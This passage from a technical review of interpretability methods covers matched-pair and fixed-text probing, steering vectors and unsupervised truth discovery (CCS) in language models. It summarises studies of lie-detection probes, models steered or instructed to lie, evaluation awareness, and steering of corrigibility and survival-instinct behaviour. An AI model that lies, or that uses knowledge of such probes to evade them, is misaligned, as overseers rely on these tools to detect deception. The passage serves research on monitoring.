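| Direction of logistic regression weights, very light penalty | (1,0) | (1,1) |

The first principal component is the direction along which the differences vary most around their average. It's undefined for the matched pairs because their differences are identical. For the other pairs, it reflects how the states vary within each class.

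Logistic regression on differences fits weights w to make w·(h⁺ − h⁻) positive in every pair. It needs no constant term, because the subtraction would cancel it. When trained on the individual states, the regression used the second entry to cancel variation in the first. Subtracting matched pairs already removes that variation, so the second entry gets no weight. Well-matched pairs can therefore prevent the tilt that Marks and Tegmark wanted to avoid.

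Pairs also reduce sampling error. Suppose the hidden states in each class have a variance of 1 along some direction, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of the average difference over n pairs is

√((2 − 2ρ)/n)

With 100 pairs and ρ = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.4/100) = 0.063. With 100 unrelated texts in each class, ρ = 0 and the standard error is √(2/100) = 0.141. Reaching 0.063 would take 500 unrelated texts per class. The smaller error comes from collecting matched texts, and the researcher gets the same direction with or without subtracting them pair by pair. But a formula for independent samples would still give an error of 0.141 for the matched texts, making the evidence look weaker than it is.

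### Averages, components and classifiers in practice

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) uses the average paired difference to change what a model does, which is a form of activation steering. Each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question and ends with a different answer letter, A or B. One letter stands for the target behaviour and the other for its opposite. The method takes the difference between the hidden states at the two letters, averages it over many questions, and adds the result to the hidden states at every token after a new prompt.

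In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect. Adding it lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer cancels other confounding variables. The answer letter is an exception because it differs within every pair. They found that hidden states always separated by letter, and also by behaviour from about a third of the way through the layers.

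In the two-feature model, let c be the letter. The paired difference is 2u + 6v when the target answer is A, and 2u − 6v when it is B. If each letter is the target answer in half the questions, the average difference is 2u. The letter cancels in this average because the dataset is balanced, but it doesn't cancel within any single pair. The differences vary only along v, so their first principal component is v, and a researcher who used that component would be steering along the letter's direction.

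This may help explain a comparison by Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They built steering vectors for seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. The average difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

| Behaviour | Average difference | First principal component of the differences | Classifier trained on individual hidden states |
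|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |

For corrigibility, the positive and negative states differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. The two-feature model predicts this result if the component tracks the letter, although Im and Li didn't test that explanation.

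They also point out that the component is undefined in the ideal case where every difference is the same. This problem depends on how the researcher computes the component. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. A pair with difference d then contributes d/2 and −d/2, so the average difference counts as variation. In the two-feature model, this version returns u when the two members of every pair share c. It returns v instead if c differs in more than one pair in nine and the differences are equally common in both directions. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so EasySteer reverses the direction if positive examples score lower than negative ones on average.

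Im and Li prove that adding the average difference to the negative states brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. An average has this property for any data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best change in behaviour. On open-ended questions, the average difference had the largest effect for four behaviours, and the classifier had the largest effect for three.

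These results are also weak evidence about which method makes the best probe. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the average difference but was much shorter. A vector's length affects steering but not how a probe ranks texts.

### Ranking a pair and classifying a single text

Researchers can also use the average difference between matched pairs as a probe on new texts that have no partner. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* computed its direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, which said that the model was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. The test prompts were not matched. The best layers did well, but the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several others.

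Matched pairs can remove a nuisance from the direction without removing it from a new text's score. With the direction 2u, the score in the two-feature model is

2u·h = 2y + 6c(u·v)

The last term is zero under the model's assumption that u and v are perpendicular. If instead u·v = 0.4, the score is 2y + 2.4c, which always has the same sign as c. When c is independent of y, the probe therefore classifies single texts at chance. But within a pair that shares c, the term 2.4c is the same for both members, so the positive one always scores 4 higher and the probe ranks every pair correctly.

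Real scores are noisier, but the advantage remains. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are 1 apart. A threshold halfway between them classifies 69% of texts correctly, and the AUROC is 0.76. If the two scores in each pair have a correlation of 0.8, the same probe on the same texts has a pair-level accuracy of 94%, meaning that the positive member scores higher in 94% of pairs.

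*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind. Merin made ten copies of each word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number, and trained probes to identify that digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. He used two standard models and two that run their layers repeatedly. An ordinary probe given one prompt at a time was right 12% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. When Merin first subtracted the ten copies' average hidden state from each one, accuracy averaged 79% to 88% in three of the models and was 92% to 97% in the fourth. Both probes were tested on kinds of problem that weren't in their training data.

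More training data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 52%. The digit changes the hidden state only slightly, while the rest of the question changes it a lot. Subtracting the average removes what the copies share.

Merin's result shows that an ordinary probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is absent. But his more sensitive probe needs all ten copies of a question, so it can't monitor a model that receives a single prompt. It also detected changes unrelated to the answer, identifying a number in an irrelevant sentence with 78% to 97% accuracy in one model, and a colour word in that sentence with at least 99%. A probe can therefore succeed on matched inputs just because the hidden states contain information about a word in the prompt.

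### Keeping pairs together

Both members of a pair must be in the same set, either training or test. Suppose "The Sun is a star" is in the training set and "The Sun is a planet" is in the test set. A probe that has memorised "statements about the Sun are true" will misclassify the test statement. Splitting pairs can therefore push accuracy below chance and hide a real signal.

The error can also go the other way. Some researchers train a classifier on differences in both orders, labelling h⁺ − h⁻ positive and h⁻ − h⁺ negative. These vectors are exact opposites, so a linear classifier without a constant term that gets one right must also get the other right. Putting one in the training set and the other in the test set therefore leaks the answer.

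Li and Kim trained on 1,600 randomly chosen sentences from each set of 2,000 and tested on the remaining 400. In a dataset made of pairs, about 80% of the test sentences would have their partners in the training set. This overlap probably has little effect on a difference-of-means probe with that many examples, and it would tend to lower accuracy. It doesn't affect their tests in which training and test sentences came from different grammatical phenomena. Merin avoided the problem by keeping all questions from the same template together.

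### Role-swapped pairs

A probe can look accurate because it gives the answer that is usually right. Researchers can expose this with pairs in which two things swap roles, which changes the correct answer but almost none of the words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs a question about whether one thing causes another with the same question with cause and effect reversed. If only one direction is correct, answering "yes" to both gets exactly half right.

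In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used role swaps to study whether a model represents the consequences of an action it doesn't take. Each prompt described a small graph in which actions A and B led through a series of states to rewards. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, had to choose the better action. Sion probed the hidden state just before the answer for information about the branch the model was about to reject.

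In his first test, the probe had to pick the state two steps along the rejected branch from six candidates. It was right for both members of only 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice. This probe represented the candidates by fixed embeddings of their labels, and it also failed to identify states given explicitly in the prompt.

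Sion then represented each candidate by the hidden state at its label in the prompt. In exploratory tests, the new probe got both members right in 68.8% of pairs. But only two states in each graph were two steps from the start, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other one scored 81.8%, so the probe could have succeeded without any information about the rejected branch.

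The role-swapped design removed this shortcut. The rejected branch now forked into two paths of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the paired graph, the two paths swapped roles. The model's choice, the candidate labels and the number of times each label appeared stayed the same.

The swap prevents a decoder from exceeding 0.5 accuracy over all graphs if it receives only information that is identical in both graphs. Such a decoder must give the same answer for both, but the correct answers differ, so it can be right for at most one.

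To apply the proof to the candidates' hidden states, Sion placed the candidates' labels before the differing lines in some prompts. The candidates' hidden states were therefore identical in both graphs, and only the hidden state before the answer could depend on which path led to the reward. Accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18) on these "late" pairs and 0.703 on "early" pairs, where the differing lines came before the labels.

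The same method identified a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy and predicted which path continued on the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy, so its failure on late pairs wasn't due to a general inability to detect signals. The 95% interval for late pairs ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so there could still be a small signal, or one that this kind of probe can't detect.

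The early pairs are better evidence that the hidden states contain information about the rejected branch. A decoder using only the candidates' hidden states scored 0.445 on them, so the probe seems to have also needed the state before the answer. But the prompt describes the whole graph, and a model could work out which path leads to a reward by tracing backwards from the reward, so the early pairs don't show that the model simulated the rejected action.

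Paired scoring also requires care about what counts as chance. Sion had planned to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs, with chance at 0.25. That figure assumes that the two guesses are independent. These three strategies have no information about the correct answer, but their scores differ:

| Strategy | Accuracy per graph | Both graphs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer within a pair | 0.5 | 0 |
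| Guess independently for each graph | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Give opposite answers, in random order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a simulation of the strategy in the last row, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Before collecting data for the role-swapped experiment, Sion switched to accuracy per graph, with chance at 0.5, and tested the average for each family of related graphs. The false positive rate then fell to between 2.2% and 2.5%, within the intended limit of 2.5%.

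## How can the text be held fixed while the condition changes?

In a fixed-text design, the model processes the same response tokens under both conditions, so differences in the text cannot explain any difference between the hidden states at those tokens. Pairing honest responses with deceptive ones does not remove this confound. In the example about Australia's capital, a researcher would run "The capital is Sydney" through the model once after the instruction to lie and once after the instruction to be honest. The difference between the two probe scores is the direct effect of the instruction on the score for that text.

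### The procedure

1. Choose a response. The researcher can write it, take it from a dataset, or have the model generate it, preferably under a prompt that belongs to neither condition.
2. Place this response after each of the two prompts, where the model's own reply would go.
3. Run the model on both texts. Feeding in a response chosen in advance is teacher forcing, and a single pass gives the hidden states at every token.
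4. Check that the response consists of the same tokens in both runs. Software sometimes splits the same characters differently when the neighbouring text changes, so identical wording doesn't guarantee identical tokens.
5. Subtract the hidden states position by position, counting from the start of the response, since the prompts may differ in length.

For the k-th token of the response, the result is

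dₖ = h(prompt A, response)ₖ − h(prompt B, response)ₖ

Before the first layer, dₖ is zero because the response's embeddings are the same in both runs. It becomes nonzero when attention brings in information from the prompt. A classifier given only the response has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since every response appears once under each label.

Teacher forcing doesn't alter the hidden states by itself, because they depend on the tokens and not on whether the model sampled them or was given them. If the supplied response is what the model would have written after that prompt, the hidden states are the same as during generation, apart from rounding errors.

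### Honest and dishonest instructions before the same statement

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used this design to look for a direction that represents honesty. They told a chat model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied the same true statement as its reply in both cases. They took the hidden state at every token of the statement, so a ten-token statement gave ten pairs.

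They reversed the sign of every other paired difference, which makes the average difference count as variation. They then took the first principal component of the differences as their direction.

The direction separated held-out examples of the two instructions with more than 90% accuracy. The statements were identical and true, so neither wording nor falsehood can explain this. But the dishonest condition therefore contained no lies. The direction could represent an intention to deceive, or a trace of the word "dishonest" in the prompt. Zou and colleagues could make a model lie by subtracting the direction and tell the truth by adding it, which shows that the direction affects behaviour. However, adding a trace of an instruction might have much the same effect as giving the instruction.

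They also used the direction as a lie detector on replies that models wrote themselves. It responded to lies but also to phrases in which the model discussed lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion". The text effect returns in this test because a probe trained on fixed text can still respond to the words in new text.

Another experiment suggests that an instruction's direct effect depends on the text. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 35.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Adding the same honesty direction for every input raised the score to 42.4%. Zou and colleagues also ran each input under instructions to answer truthfully and untruthfully. Adding the resulting difference in hidden states for that input raised the score to 54.0%.

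### Contrastive teacher forcing

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) applies the design to full answers and calls it contrastive teacher forcing. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first answered 12 prompts in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt that asked only for a direct and concise answer, so neither of the conditions under study produced the text.

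The model then processed each answer after two opposite system prompts. One described "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other a cautious and helpful writer. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token numbers) confirmed that the answer's tokens were identical in every pair. The method averaged the hidden states over the answer and subtracted one average from the other. With 12 prompts and 24 layers, this gave 288 differences per subject. The method kept the four main directions for each subject and combined them into a shared set of eight.

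A reckless writer might also write in a different style, so the directions could represent style instead of character. To test this, the study repeated the extraction with 12 contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, and 12 in topic. It measured the overlap between two sets of directions as

overlap = (1/8) Σ cos²θᵢ, for i = 1 to 8

The angles θᵢ come from matching the two sets as closely as possible, one direction at a time. The overlap is 1 if the sets span the same space, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about 0.0016 for random sets in a model of this size. The persona directions had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both below a limit of 0.30 chosen in advance.

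The persona directions are therefore mostly distinct from the style directions, but an average over eight can hide a close match in one or two. The squared cosines for style sum to 8 × 0.182 = 1.46, and only the first one or two are appreciably above zero. If two account for nearly all of the total, they average 0.73, or an angle of about 31 degrees. A probe that relied on those two directions could still respond largely to style.

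The neutral answer also affects what the method measures. In the Australian example, the direct effect was 0.8 on one text and 0.5 on the other, and a neutral text could give a third value. The effect on a sensible medical answer may differ from the effect on the dangerous answer a reckless writer would give. According to the paper, a difference in hidden states doesn't show that the model would act on either description.

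### How long a prompt's influence lasts

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in the hidden states as more text follows it. If the model had written its own text after each prompt, differences in the hidden states could have come from either the prompts or the different words that followed. Xiang therefore put the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measured the prompt offset, which is the difference dₖ from the procedure above, taken t tokens after the prompt.

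The study used 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence with and without one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Eight passages from Wikipedia followed each pair. The offset shrank roughly as a power of distance:

size of the offset ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means faster forgetting. These are average values of α over the four kinds of pair:

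| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. With α = 0.6, the offset shrinks by about a third each time the distance doubles, and to a twelfth of its size when the distance grows 64-fold. How much the prompts differed hardly affected α. In a late layer of trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.70 when the prompts were unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed by one word.

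The decay seems to be caused mainly by dilution. A 25-token prompt makes up half of the context after 25 more tokens, but only 2.4% after 1,000. If every token attended equally to all earlier ones, the prompt's share of attention would shrink almost in proportion to 1/t. From the second layer on, a token can also pick up information about the prompt from earlier tokens in the passage, which slows the decay. Xiang tested this explanation by increasing attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution. In a late layer of trained Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost in attention to tokens at the start of the passage lowered α only to 0.53. Both changes made the model worse at predicting text, so it was not working quite normally, but the comparison supports dilution as the cause.

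Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions on the architecture, the offset must eventually shrink at least as fast as 1/t times powers of log t. The constants in this bound are too large to give useful predictions for the trained models at the lengths tested, so the exponents in the table come only from measurement.

This decay matters for any probe trained on fixed text. In trained models, hidden states varied between passages about as much at long distances as at short ones, so the signal shrinks while the noise stays about the same. If the average scores under two prompts are 3 standard deviations apart near the start of a response, and the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.98. If the gap then shrinks to a twelfth of that, or 0.25 standard deviations, the AUROC falls to 0.57. Averaging over a long response also weakens the signal. If the offset decays with α = 0.6 from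 the first token onwards, its average over the first 50 tokens is about five times its average over the first 1,000.

The offset's direction also changes with the passage. In layers 6 to 11 of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.52 to 0.57 for the offset's overall size, but 0.58 to 0.67 for the part that pointed the same way in every passage. A linear probe has fixed weights, so only that shared part can make its average score differ between the prompts. The probe may therefore stop distinguishing the prompts while the prompt still affects the hidden states.

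### What survives in the words

Xiang then had the models generate text freely and tested whether the text alone could be used to identify the prompt. For each prompt in three hand-written scenes, a model generated 32 continuations. A logistic regression predicted which of two prompts preceded a short window of text, using only the window's token counts. The window was 32 tokens long for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8 for Pythia-160m.

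At 512 tokens, the probe could identify the prompt's language with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia (chance is 0.5). It could not detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But under shared text, the offset for language faded about as fast as the offset for a one-word change. The prompt's language therefore seems to remain detectable because the model keeps processing its own earlier text in that language. Some of Qwen's continuations switched language partway through, so even this information can be lost.

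A probe on freely generated text could thus identify the prompt's language after hundreds of tokens even if the hidden states retained almost nothing directly from the prompt. The negative results are weaker evidence because token counts from such short windows are a crude text-only baseline, and a better classifier might have identified the genre.

### Separating the two routes with a steering vector

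Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the direct effect and the text effect in the same experiments. They studied valence, or how good or bad a state is, and measured the model's choices instead of a probe's score. Their steering vector was a difference-of-means direction between passages about positive states, such as contentment, and passages about negative ones, such as dread. They removed from it the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most.

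In each session, a model described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Berg and Kaiser added a multiple of the vector, positive or negative, while the model processed and wrote about one zone, but not the other. They then switched steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. They measured the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

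Steering could affect this choice by changing the descriptions, which the model could still read. It could also affect the choice through the KV cache, which stores the keys and values computed for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process those tokens again. The entries for the steered zone still reflect the steering after it stops.

Berg and Kaiser separated these routes by having the model process the finished transcript again without steering, which produced a new cache from the same tokens. In OLMo-2-32B, the margin with this unsteered cache still rose as the original steering became more positive, which is the text effect. The margin generally rose more steeply with the original cache. The difference between the margins with the two caches gives the direct effect.

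This comparison still uses descriptions that the model wrote under steering, and the hidden trace might matter only in combination with such text. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering, then applied the vector only while the model processed the finished text to build a new cache. More positive steering again raised the margin in OLMo-2-32B, while random directions of the same size had much smaller effects.

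In the notation from the Australian example, the first experiment measures the direct effect as h(1, T₁) − h(0, T₁), and the second as h(1, T₀) − h(0, T₀). A large gap between them would indicate that the effect of steering depends on the text. The two estimates were similar across models. In a matched comparison, they differed detectably in only three of the seven models, by 11% to 16% of the effect.

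In one session from the second experiment, for example, the descriptions made the steered zone sound warm and the other zone sterile. Without steering, the margin was 1.78, so the model favoured the warm zone by odds of about 6 to 1. With positive steering in the cache, the margin was 3.53, or odds of about 34 to 1. The model chose the same zone both times, so its answer alone would not have shown the effect.

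The direct effect was robust in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B) but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown one, as expected if the trace concerns value. When they combined the two questions, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. However, the result for Qwen3-32B came entirely from the question about avoiding, and the effect in Gemma-3-27B shrank at the strongest doses.

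These experiments separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the text more cleanly than a comparison of two instructions does, because the prompts are identical as well as the responses. They also show that the models use the hidden trace, which a probe could not show. But a steering vector is an artificial condition, and the size of its effect is little evidence of how large a trace an ordinary instruction would leave in the cache.

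Fixing the text doesn't establish what the trace represents either. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. In the three models tested, steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering the model's visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08. The trace therefore seems to represent the zone's value more than any state of the model.

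### Prompts of different length and content

When the condition is an instruction, the prompts have to differ, often in length too. In models with rotary position encodings, which include Pythia and Qwen, attention depends on the distance between tokens. A longer prompt leaves the distances within the response unchanged, but its extra tokens compete for attention. In models with absolute position embeddings, a longer prompt also changes the position embedding of every response token.

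Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, estimated how much length can matter. Twelve models classified news articles with and without worked examples in the prompt, which made the prompt five to eight times longer. Ovcharov measured the shift in the hidden state at the point of classification as

shift = 1 − cos(h without examples, h with examples)

He then replaced the examples with random text of the same length, which produced 11% of the original shift in Qwen3-32B and 79% in Llama-3.3-70B. Ovcharov's abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, but only three of the twelve models fall within it.

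This control can change a study's conclusion. The total shift barely correlated with how much the examples helped a model (0.20), but after Ovcharov subtracted the shift from random text, the correlation was 0.65 across ten models. With so few models, that is suggestive at best. Cosine distances also don't add up like lengths along a line, so the remainder isn't exactly the effect of the examples' content. Random text could move a hidden state in a different direction from real examples and still reduce the remainder. As Ovcharov acknowledges, random text also differs from real text in grammar and predictability, so the control doesn't isolate length.

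A simpler method is to make the prompts equally long. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts for a multiple-choice question, one asking for the correct options and the other for the incorrect ones. They padded the instructions to the same number of tokens and ended both prompts with a new token that had no learned meaning, so that they could compare the hidden states at the same token in the same position.

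In Qwen2.5-7B, the two framings were largely mixed in the early layers and clearly separate in the middle ones. Shuffling the labels removed most of the measured separation, so it wasn't an artefact of searching through many layers and groups of entries. The hidden states also affect the answers. When Gao and colleagues swapped the states at the added token between paired prompts in a range of middle layers, accuracy on a Chinese medical benchmark rose from 77.1% to 80.3% for questions asking for correct options, and from 74.4% to 77.5% for those asking for incorrect ones.

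Padding controls for length and position, but the instructions still differ in both task and wording. The shuffled labels can't show which of these the probe detects, since the real labels match both. Using several phrasings of each instruction helps, because a trace of one particular word is then less likely to separate the conditions. The style and topic contrasts in the persona study provide another check by showing how other changes to the system prompt affect the hidden states at the same response tokens.

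### States that depend on the model's own choices

A supplied response can also prevent the state under study from arising. Suppose a model told to lie about Australia's capital would have answered "Sydney". If the researcher supplies "Canberra" instead, the later hidden states follow a context without the lie. They may reflect a failed attempt to follow the instruction, or a change of plan. A small direct effect measured with this text would not show that the effect is small when the model lies.

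Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring all four combinations of instruction and text, as in the Australian example, so that each instruction also appears with the response it produced. Berg and Kaiser's two experiments do this for steering. In a related preliminary test, Xiang found that passages the model had generated from the prompt gave values of α within 0.1 of those for human-written passages. This suggests that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend much on who wrote the text, but Xiang didn't test whether lying leaves the same trace in both cases.

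Another option is to measure the hidden state before the response begins. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) does this for models that judge statements as "True" or "False" after neutral, truthful or deceptive instructions. Its probes read the hidden state at the last token before the answer and predict which answer the instruction calls for. The model has written nothing at that point, but this hidden state determines what it will say first. Each instruction has its own probe, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the instruction.

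Within a single instruction, however, the answer and the truth of the statement are correlated. A model that follows a deceptive instruction says "False" to every statement it takes to be true, so a probe could predict the answer by detecting truth and reversing it. Testing a probe trained in the truthful condition on hidden states from the deceptive condition would help show whether it detects the truth or the answer, because each statement's truth stays the same while the expected answer reverses.

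## What can still mislead a paired comparison?

Matched pairs and fixed text remove whatever the two members of a pair share, but the members can still differ in several properties, and a probe may pick up the wrong one. This risk is greatest when researchers train a probe on pairs without labels, because the strongest difference may not be the one they want. If every pair uses the same two instructions, the wording of those instructions also becomes part of every difference.

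### Finding truth without labels

Labels are hard to obtain when people don't know the answers, as may happen with AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using labels. It pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so one member of each pair is true and the other is false.

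The two members also end in different words, which a probe could easily detect. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" state. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each member a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

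confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
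| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the third row. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made both answers equally common, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%.

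### Why the loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any binary feature of the questions can satisfy the loss. Let f be a feature that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Define a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Then

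consistency = [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = [f − f]² = 0

confidence = min(f, 1 − f)² = 0, because either f or 1 − f is zero

answer = ½ [f + (1 − (1 − f))] = f

The loss is as low as possible, and the probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that contain a z.

A second theorem shows that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is another probe that has the same loss and sorts the questions that way. The second probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the first probe's answer disagrees with the sorting. The consistency term becomes [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]², which has the same value as before. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this asymmetry a flaw and use a symmetric version, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which stays the same.

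Both theorems are about the loss. They don't show that a linear probe can compute the feature, or that training would find it. An extension of the two-feature model shows what the hidden states would need to contain. Let s be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Let t be +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and let d be an irrelevant feature of the question, also +1 or −1. Suppose that

hidden state = s·r + β·st·u + γ·d·v + δ·sd·w

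where r, u, v and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The product st is +1 when the offered answer is true, and sd is +1 when the offered answer matches the irrelevant feature. If t and d are balanced, subtracting the averages removes s·r. The term γ·d·v is the same in both members, so it cancels in the paired difference, leaving

2βt·u + 2δd·w

A probe along u recovers the truth, and a probe along w recovers the irrelevant feature. Either probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if its weights are large enough, so which one training finds depends on how training starts and proceeds. The first principal component of the differences is u if β is larger than δ, and w if δ is larger.

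### Finding Alice's opinion instead

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Each pair contained two versions of the same review, one with "positive" as the verdict and one with "negative". They compared CCS with two other methods that use no labels: the first principal component of the paired differences, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. With an ordinary prompt, all three methods classified the reviews well.

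The researchers then added a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the review itself. Logistic regression with labels still worked well for the review, so that information remained linearly readable.

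In another test, every prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", again at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, while principal components and k-means identified the added word. CCS was less predictable across 50 runs with different starting weights, and many of the runs identified the word with 100% accuracy.

It's unclear what the probe detected in the first test. Farquhar and colleagues note that it might detect only whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt, without representing Alice's beliefs. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice, so her opinion was the best guess for the next word. Either way, the method found something other than the review's sentiment.

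The effect was weaker in less contrived settings. In one, example answers showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then repeated her wrong answers on new texts about companies, but the other two methods remained mostly accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a clear effect in the first test only after the prompt stated Alice's view several times.

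### The case for CCS

Burns and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. A probe that detects a quirk of one dataset shouldn't work on others, but CCS trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets. They also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, starting prompts with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to unusual text and not to the falsehoods.

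The transfer results are good evidence that a truth-like feature is often the strongest difference within ordinary pairs, but weaker evidence that the consistency loss helps. Classifying by the first principal component of the paired differences, without the consistency loss, still averaged 70.1%, so most of the success seems to come from using pairs.

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, offers a more general defence, arguing that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and may recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Burns expects a model to have relatively few truth-like features, which would make it feasible to identify the model's own knowledge among them. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, doubts this. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt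 it, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs are consistent under negation. Nobody has counted these features, but the burden of proof seems to lie with the defenders, since a user without labels can't tell which of several consistent features the probe has found.

Later work has fixed some weaknesses of CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces the training procedure with a calculation that has an exact solution. This performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on starting weights, but it can still consistently find the wrong feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem by sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting averages within each cluster. In the model above, this removes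 δ·sd·w if the clusters correspond to d, but it removes the truth signal if they correspond to t.

### Harder tests in 2026

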